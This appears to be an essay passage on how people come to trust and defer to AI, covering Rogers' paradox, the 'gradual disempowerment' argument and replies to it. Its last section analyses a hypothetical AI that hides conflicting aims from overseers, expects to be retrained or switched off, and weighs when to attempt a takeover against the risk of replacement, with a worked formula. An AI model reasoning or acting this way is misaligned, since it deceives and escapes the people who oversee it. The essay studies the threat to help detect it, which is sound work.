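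Agreement among users of the same AI system is weak evidence that the system is right. Suppose you ask five friends a question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But if all five ask the same chatbot and repeat its answer, the majority will be wrong as often as the chatbot is.

Copying may not benefit a population in the long run. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) applies Alan Rogers' 1988 result to people who learn from AI. Suppose that up-to-date knowledge is worth 10 points and the effort of finding it out for yourself subtracts 3, so independent learners get 7. Copying takes no effort, but copied knowledge may be out of date. Copiers do better at first, so copying spreads, but then fewer people find out anything new and more of what people copy is out of date.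 The mix of copiers and independent learners settles when copied knowledge is current 70% of the time. Everyone then gets 7 on average, the same as before anybody copied. AI could avoid this result by discovering new things itself or making independent learning easier.

Most people have some protection because they can currently stop following a chatbot and switch to another or ask a friend. But they first have to notice that something is wrong, and another chatbot may make the same mistake. Three leading models all failed Marcoccia's hardest film question. People may also become less willing to ask other people. After five days in Akbulut's study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts, and in two of the three groups their comfort with asking people had fallen.

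Finally, unlike a prestigious hunter, a chatbot doesn't need its followers' help or gifts, but the company that runs it needs customers. This gives users some leverage, though the company could respond by making the chatbot more flattering instead of more accurate. Akbulut and colleagues cite a finding by Cheng and co-authors that language models gave more flattering personal advice than people did.

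Prestige is therefore an imperfect model of trust in AI. The comparison is most reassuring where users can check the results and switch to another source, as programmers can when code fails to run.

### Losing influence without a contest

People might also hand power to AI systems they do not particularly trust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even if no AI system seeks power.

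Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. Part of the reason is that people vote and buy things, but these institutions also need human labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and firms need staff. This gives ordinary people leverage, which they would lose if AI could do the same work better or more cheaply, much as a vervet that provided food lost some of its standing when a second provider appeared.

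Competition could make the change hard to stop. A firm that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that lets AI decide. Workers then earn less and have less influence as consumers. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. As more of social and cultural life depends on AI, refusing to use it also puts people at a disadvantage.

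Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are now but have little say over where society is going. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford food or energy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and other resources.

Much deference to AI systems would not involve prestige. A manager who doubts an AI system's judgement might still use it because competitors do, much as people in Robin Hanson's account defer because others would punish them for refusing.

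*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the argument does not explain why all humans would lose power. If wages disappear, income goes to the people who own the companies and machines, and they could have AI systems invest for them. Even if AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Heads of state and company bosses would also have truthful AI advisers warning them that they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to coordinate. On this view, a small group of people would probably become extremely powerful, unless the AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they do not do what people want. The essay's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

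One reply is that good advisers help only people who want to listen. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that satisfies unwise people's preferences will not make them wise. For example, an obedient adviser may not give bad news to a president who prefers not to hear it.

The objection is still strong against the claim that every human would lose power. It is much less reassuring for people who own little and live mainly on their wages, because they could lose their influence even if the objection is correct.

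Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out people who organise, protest or change the rules once they see what is happening. This objection is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance can fail, and Jedlička expects that conflict over AI could itself be very disruptive.

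### Helpful until it no longer needs people

Another argument combines prestige with coercion. An agent with aims of its own might be helpful because people give more responsibility to systems they trust. Once it no longer depended on people, it could pursue its aims at their expense. Would-be dictators have often won people's trust before showing how ruthless they were.

The argument needs several premises:

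1. The agent has aims that conflict with what people want and extend beyond its current task.
2. It understands that people could retrain it or switch it off, and it can hide its aims from them.
3. Its aims last until it has an opportunity to act, despite further training and the arrival of newer models.
4. It expects people to become unable to stop it.
5. It would then gain more by taking control than by continuing to help.

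The promise-keeping experiment with o3 gives some support to part of the second premise, because it showed that a model's good behaviour can depend on what it expects to be rewarded. It did not show that o3 had any long-term aims.

The third premise is demanding, because developers regularly replace their models. Suppose an agent has nothing to gain from helping and can try to take control only once. Its chance of success is q₁ if it tries now and q₂ if it waits a year, but there is a probability d that developers will replace it before then. Waiting is better only if

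(1 − d)q₂ > q₁

Suppose an AI agent has a 40% chance of success if it acts now and a 60% chance if it waits, but it may be replaced while it waits. If the risk of replacement is 10%, waiting gives it a 54% chance overall, so it should wait. If the risk is 50%, waiting gives it only a 30% chance, so it should act now, even though it will probably fail. Frequent replacement could therefore lead such agents to reveal themselves early. This would not work if an agent expected its successors to share its aims, perhaps because it was helping to train them.

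The obvious objection to the whole argument is that a well-aligned system would be helpful too. If good behaviour counts as a sign of a hidden plan, nothing an AI system does could clear it of suspicion.

An example with invented numbers shows what a good record can establish. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system is well aligned, a 15% chance that it has bad aims and hides them poorly, and a 5% chance that it has bad aims and is patient. An aligned system or a patient one would be certain to behave well for a year, while one that hides its aims poorly would have only a 10% chance of doing so. After a year of good behaviour, the chance that the system is aligned rises to about 92%, the chance that it has poorly hidden bad aims falls to about 2%, and the chance that it has bad aims and is patient rises to about 6%.

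The good record makes it more likely that the system is aligned, mostly by making poorly hidden bad aims less likely. But an aligned system is still 16 times as likely as a patient one with a hidden plan, because good behaviour doesn't help distinguish between the two.

To tell the two apart, researchers would need a situation in which the two would behave differently, such as one where the agent believes nobody can correct it any more. Researchers could try to create that belief with invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders. A patient agent that suspected a test would keep behaving well, so bad behavior would be much more informative than good behavior.
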